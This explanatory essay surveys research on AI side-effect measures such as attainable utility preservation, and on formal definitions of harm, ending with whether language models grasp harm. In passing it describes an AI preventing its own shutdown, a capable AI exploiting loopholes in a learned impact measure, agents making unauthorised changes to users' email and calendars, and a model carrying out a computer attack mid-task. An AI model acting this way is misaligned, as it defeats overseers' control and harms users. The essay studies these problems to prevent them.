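Suppose there are two auxiliary goals and both *Q* values are 10 if the AI does nothing. Taking a short cut through a vase lowers them to 4 and 9, so the penalty is (6 + 1)/20 = 0.35. Walking round it lowers them to 9.8 and 9.9, a penalty of 0.015. If λ is 1, the short cut is worthwhile only if it earns at least 0.335 more reward than walking round. The AI avoids breaking the vase because that would affect its ability to do other things, even though nobody has told it that vases are valuable.

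AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an AI about to be shut down could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on increases its ability to achieve almost any goal.

Turner and his co-authors tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals by default. In one of them, the AI had to reach a goal without wedging a crate into a corner. AUP got the best outcome in all five worlds, and an ordinary learner got it in two. AUP with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and AUP with an inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt.

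A harder test followed in 2020. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The AI earned reward for jobs such as creating grey cells in marked areas. The researchers separately scored how much it disturbed green cells, which made no difference to its main reward. They used just one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The results, compared with an ordinary learner, were:

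| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Add grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | Lower |
| Add grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder method, which penalized the AI for any cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the static tasks. But in the task with random new cells, the AI usually earned no reward under this method. AUP failed in a similar way when the researchers set λ too high, because the AI stopped moving.

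These results are good evidence that a measure can protect something people value without any information about their values. But SafeLife contains few kinds of things, and most randomly chosen goals in the real world would concern details such as the positions of air molecules. To make vases count for more than air, someone has to choose the auxiliary goals or decide which features of the world the AI represents. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP also protects the agent's own options, which may not be the ones people need. Schimpf and Fluri examined AUP and two related methods in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* and found that none distinguishes good high impact from bad.

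### Shah's conjecture

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, responded to Turner's list by conjecturing that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. His example was AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values would presumably treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours, so it would either permit a catastrophe there or forbid a harmless program here.

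Usefulness must be one of the conditions because the other two are easy to meet without it. Shah described an AI that can gain at most 1 from its task but receives a penalty of 2 for doing anything at all. The AI would do nothing, and Shah reckoned that the penalty would still satisfy nearly all of Turner's requirements.

Turner replied that people who lose at Go can still switch the program off and carry on, whereas a real catastrophe destroys their ability to achieve their goals. A single defeat would be a permanent loss only to people whose goal was never to lose, and he thought human goals are not like that. Another participant suggested that never causing an instance of extreme suffering might be such a goal. Turner doubted that people have this goal. The case is still difficult for AUP, because leaving everyone's options open afterwards does not undo the suffering.

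Shah said he had not proved his conjecture or argued for it strongly enough that everyone should mostly believe it. In 2019 he said more cautiously that he expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two conditions. The AlphaGo example also has a weakness. People who cared that much about Go would behave very differently after losing, and an impact measure might detect the difference without anyone specifying what they valued.

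Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed one of the measures that Schimpf and Fluri examined, largely agreed with Shah in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special and people wanted to keep it. But Krakovna did not think it was very important for a measure to be value-agnostic. She called work on side effects "minimalistic value alignment", since a general rule such as low impact might be easier to capture than everything people want.

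On this view, a measure can use some information about values as long as it is easier to get right than human values as a whole. Krakovna was not certain it would be easier, but she thought a separate term for low impact could make an AI's goal easier for people to interpret. Some of the information about values may also be easy to obtain. Turner and colleagues mention a method that infers preferences from the initial state of an AI's surroundings. For example, if a room contains intact vases, people have probably been taking care not to break them.

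Turner has warned against concluding too quickly that a problem requires value-laden information. One definition may need it when another way of getting the same behaviour does not, and he thought that building an AI that only does small things should not require a full specification of human values. That seems right, but Shah conjectures that an impact measure needs *some* information about values. His conjecture is supported by the fact that someone must choose AUP's auxiliary goals, or the features of the world they depend on.

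### Big changes and important changes

A different objection, raised in the comments on Yudkowsky's article *Low impact*, is that nobody needs to define impact, because an AI could learn which changes people object to. The archived comments are unsigned, but the objector is probably the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The reply is Yudkowsky's, since its writer mentions editing the article.

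The objector imagines an AI that avoids any change it predicts a human would call problematic. Suppose the AI can learn the concept "big change" but not "important change". If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can at least give every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. A reasonable learner should predict at least that well, so it should be at least as safe as an AI that first learns a measure of impact and then uses it. A 1 per cent chance could be enough to make the AI careful. If an important change would do 1,000 times as much harm as the plan does good, the expected harm is 10 times the benefit, so the AI should avoid the change or ask.

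Yudkowsky's first worry was that the AI would have to ask humans too often. He imagined ten human checkers, each able to make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 checks in total. Suppose the AI flagged 1,000 big changes a day and gave each the same 1 per cent chance of being important. About ten would be important, and the checkers would reach fewer than half of those ten.

His main worry was again about cases that the examples did not cover, since a more capable AI will consider plans that nobody has labelled. It will also favour plans that its predictor classifies as harmless, including any that are misclassified. The 1 per cent then no longer applies, because the AI is not choosing plans at random from the kind that people labelled. Yudkowsky compared this to the way the right pattern of static can fool an image recogniser. He argued that if low impact has a simple core that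 people understand, they can be more confident about how it will apply to new plans.

The objector also thought the main change to worry about was the move from a weak AI with "dumb plans" to a smarter one with cleverer plans. But he thought machine learning had a better record than working things out by hand, and that low impact was unlikely to have a clean definition. Yudkowsky's own failed definitions support his doubt about a clean definition, though they don't show that a learned measure would be safe. A capable AI would look for loopholes in any measure, whether it was learned or written by hand.

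### Work since 2025

In recent work on side effects, people often decide openly what should count. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a version of AUP the fourth of five ranked goals and lets the designer choose the auxiliary functions, such as whether the AI's off switch still works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary functions with scores from a group of evaluators, which can include smaller AI models.

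Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, keep a baseline, the world in which nobody deploys the AI, but judge outcomes by the designer's own preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than this baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. If the world without the AI is worth 100 and the unrelated one is worth 0, an AI that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.9, and one that undoes most of what people have built might leave it at 10. The definition is meant for proving theorems about AI systems, so nobody has to write the preferences down, but it still depends on them.

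*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied side effects in agents built on language models by testing finished systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines a side effect as any change that the user did not authorise, however small. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two emails with the same subject. An agent that picks one without asking goes beyond its instructions, though it changes almost nothing by any physical measure.

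Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous requests like this one. Authorisation is much narrower than human values, since it concerns what one user has permitted for one task. The researchers could check it automatically because they had specified the permitted changes for every task in advance, which people rarely do when they instruct an assistant.

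## Personhood and harm: definitions, training examples and language models

People can rarely list every permitted change in advance, but they can give an AI labelled examples and let it work out the rule. Arbital uses the word "person" to show how this could go wrong. Suppose that programmers who eat meat want an AI not to harm people, and train it on these cases:

- Rocks and shoes are not people.
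- Cats are not people, though they are sometimes valuable to people.
- Alice, Bob and Carol are people, and the AI should not kill them.
- For chimpanzees, dolphins and the AI itself, the programmers are unsure, so the AI should ask.

The AI then finds a cryonically suspended brain, which someone has preserved at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving it. Nobody thought to label such a case. The brain is cold, still and silent, so by many obvious measures it is more like a rock than like Alice.

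At least two rules fit the programmers' definite labels: "can hold a conversation" and "can hold a conversation, or could if someone revived it". Both give the same labels to Alice, the cat and the shoe, but they label the brain differently. A learner that prefers simple rules will choose the shorter one and classify the brain as a thing. If the programmers notice that this rule also misclassifies Alice when she is under anaesthetic, they can add that case, but the AI might then learn "will hold a conversation again within a day". A rule based on human DNA would protect the brain, but it would also protect hair clippings.

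Telling the AI to ask when it is unsure doesn't solve the problem, because it may be confident. According to Arbital, the simple rule would likely label the brain a non-person, and the AI might assign that label a very high probability. The programmers would want the AI to presume that the brain is a person until someone shows otherwise, because of inductive risk. If destroying a person is 99 times as bad as needlessly storing a dead brain, the AI should protect the brain whenever the chance that it is a person exceeds 1 in 100. To get this right, the AI needs to know why people care about minds and how bad each mistake would be, but the labels contain very little information about either.

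### Does every learning algorithm contain values?

Any finite set of examples leaves gaps like this, whatever the category. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), argues that because of such gaps, the machine learning algorithms people use for real decisions could not be free of values even if a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives designed them. The data always fit many conclusions, so a learner needs assumptions that do not come from the data. Defenders of the value-free ideal would allow only epistemic assumptions, usually those listed by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

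Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that Kuhn's list is not neutral. The list favours theories consistent with accepted ones. Longino replies that if accepted theories have helped to keep women invisible, there is a reason to favour novel theories instead. The choice between consistency and novelty is then made partly on social grounds.

Johnson's most concrete case is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The trials did not account for average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson thinks the trial researchers were following an epistemic value, simplicity, and that treating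 the male body as the standard case also introduced a social hierarchy.

A defender of the value-free ideal could correctly fault the Ambien trials on accuracy alone, since the dose was wrong for many patients and better testing would have revealed this without any appeal to politics. But no trial can test for every difference between patients. Someone has to decide which differences to look for, and that decision depends partly on whose injuries they worry about.

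Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), finds some of these arguments too quick. Suppose a chemist has seen one sample of a salt, with a particular crystal form, and believes that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The chemist concludes that other samples of the salt will probably have the same form. The sample alone does not establish this conclusion. The chemist also relies on a belief about crystals, which is not a moral or political value. David Hume argued that nothing ultimately justifies beliefs of this kind. If he was right, moral values cannot justify them either, so the lack of a justification does not show that the chemist must have relied on moral values.

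Sterkenburg still accepts Johnson's conclusion, for a more practical reason. Real engineers cannot write down everything they believe about a subject, and practical considerations also shape the assumptions they build in. They have to choose data too. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten digits from mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York. It made mistakes on styles of writing missing from the training set. Whether Buffalo's handwriting is representative enough depends on what people will use the program for.

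The chemist's case also shows why "person" is harder than most categories. A chemist with a false belief about crystals can close Johnson's gap by growing another sample and examining it. The same gap exists when an AI labels the suspended brain, but more physical data will not close it. The AI could measure the brain in every detail and find nothing wrong with its label, unless it already had some idea of what makes people want to protect one another.

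### Defining harm with a default action

An AI that knows who is a person still has to know what would harm them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a formula based on the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. If the AI took action *a* and the outcome was *y*, the harm is

*h* = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *y*)}

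Here *ā* is a default action, such as giving no treatment, and the sum runs over the outcomes *y*\* that the default might have produced in the same case. *U* is the utility function of the person affected. Because of the "max", only losses count, so one patient's good result does not cancel another's bad one.

Their example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. If a treatment's effect on a patient is independent of whether that patient would have recovered anyway, the results are:

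| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 60% + half of 40% = 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

Both treatments raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent, so an AI that maximises expected survival has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. To capture this preference, they subtract λ*h* from the utility, where *h* is the harm and λ is how strongly the user wants to avoid causing it. If λ is 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

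They also proved that adjusting the scores an AI gives to actions and outcomes cannot fix this in general. Whatever the scores, if the person affected cares about outcomes at all, the AI will choose a needlessly harmful action in some changed circumstances. To avoid this, the AI needs a causal model from which it can work out what would have happened otherwise.

The causal model is factual, but the user must also supply the utility function and the default action, and both depend on values. Richens and colleagues compare a passing bystander with a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1, when both do nothing for a patient with this disease. The bystander's default is to do nothing, so the harm is 0. The doctor's default is Treatment 1, which would have saved 60 per cent of the patients who die untreated. That is 30 per cent of all patients, so the expected harm is 0.3. The bystander and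 the doctor did the same thing with the same results, and the harm differs only because they ought to have done different things.

The choice of utility function matters just as much. Richens and colleagues applied their formula to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a dose of zero as the default. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the benefit. But their utility function included only the severity of the patient's symptoms, so a side effect that left those symptoms unchanged would not have counted as harm.

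A user may also have to choose which causal paths to include. In one example, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Richens and colleagues use the same causal model for both, but they think the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. They get these answers by ignoring the prevented theft in the first case and counting the prevented torture in the second, where they judge the overall effect to be the "morally relevant harm". That judgment may well be right, but it is a moral one, and they made it before they applied the formula.

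### Defining harm with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, *d*, instead of a default action. On their definition an act harms someone if it leads to an outcome *o* that meets two conditions:

1. *u*(*o*) < *d*, so the person ends up below the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o*′, so that *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

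The definition of harm uses a broader notion of cause than "it would not have happened otherwise". Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still killed him, and the definition counts it as a harm.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they measure the size of a harm as

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*))

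and apply this to the same two treatments. With being cured as the default, they conclude that Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent of patients, since it kills that many, including those whom the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent. Of the 20 per cent who die after receiving it, four in five would have lived if they had received Treatment 2 instead.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital harms nobody by treating nobody, and so would prefer no treatment to Treatment 2. It would have that preference only if it cared about little except harm. On the combined score, no treatment gets 0.5 and Treatment 2 gets 0.8 − 0.1λ, so no treatment scores higher only when λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors normally measure a drug's harms against a placebo. If another drug would have worked better for some patients, people call the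 first one less effective for them, not harmful.

The default can also reverse a decision. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medicine that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that either cures them (1) or kills them (0). Suppose that the operation kills one patient in ten. The average shortfall from the default is then:

| Default utility | Medicine | Operation | Less harmful choice |
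|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.5 | 0.1 | Operation |
| 0.5 (the patient is used to the medicine) | 0 | 0.05 | Medicine |

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer says the only alternative was to do nothing, which would have hurt Bob more. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered round the obstacle. A stricter version of the definition also requires that the alternative would not have left Bob worse off. Under that version, the car harmed him only if alerting him counts as an alternative.

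Neither group offers a general method for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because reasonable people disagree about harm. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than the default in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending their life may also have different defaults in mind. Values therefore remain part of "harm", but the definitions show where they enter. For example, Bob and the manufacturer can agree about the crash and see that they disagree about what options the car had.

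### When comparisons of harm go in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a problem with simply counting how many people a treatment leaves worse off. They describe three imaginary options for patients with latent tuberculosis, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure with no side effects):

| Option | Outcomes | Average utility, scale A | Average utility, scale B |
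|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get a less resistant form (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 5.0 | 5.8 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment.

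Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which can never rank treatments in a circle. But scales A and B put the treatments in opposite orders, even though both rank the outcomes the same way from worst to best. Choosing a suitable scale can produce any order of the treatments, so their solution also depends on how bad people think each outcome is. Using a single default for every comparison would remove the circle too, because each treatment would then have only one harm score, but someone would have to choose the default.

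*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent definition that does not require a fixed default. For an action that is better on average than some alternative, it measures the proportion of people for whom the action is worse. The user still has to decide which outcomes count as better.

### Do language models already understand harm?

Arbital's warning was about an AI that understands the physical world well but has seen few or incomplete examples of a value-laden category. Large language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about cryonics, euthanasia and tipping. Their training data therefore probably includes the considerations that the programmers forgot to put in their labels.

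Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this matters for how hard alignment is. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to follow people's directions and act within moral constraints fairly well. Barnett claimed that human values had turned out to be easier to specify than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought, since GPT-4 already contained a good approximation of them. In Arbital's terms, the message describing the boundary of "harm" can be short if the model already contains the long part of the description. Barnett did not claim that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected AIs never to understand human values.

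One reply is that knowing human values was never the main worry, because an AI can know what people value without caring about it. Barnett accepted that distinction and said his argument was only about specification. Another reply is that an approximation of human values may be good enough for answering questions but not for directing a far more capable AI, which could exploit the approximation's errors. Yudkowsky had made the same point about learned measures of side effects.

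For familiar examples, Barnett's argument weakens Arbital's case. A programmer today would not need to teach a model from scratch that a suspended brain might be a person. The argument is less persuasive where the answer depends on a default that people do not share. A model may have learned that American waiters expect tips and that many European ones do not. If someone asks it whether leaving no tip is harmful, its answer still has to be based on one default or the other, and a user who gets a confident answer may not notice which.

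A model could also recognise harm and cause it anyway. It might label an attack on someone's computer as harmful when asked, but carry out the same attack during a task because the question of harm never came up. A better definition of "harm" would not prevent this, since the model could already apply the word correctly.
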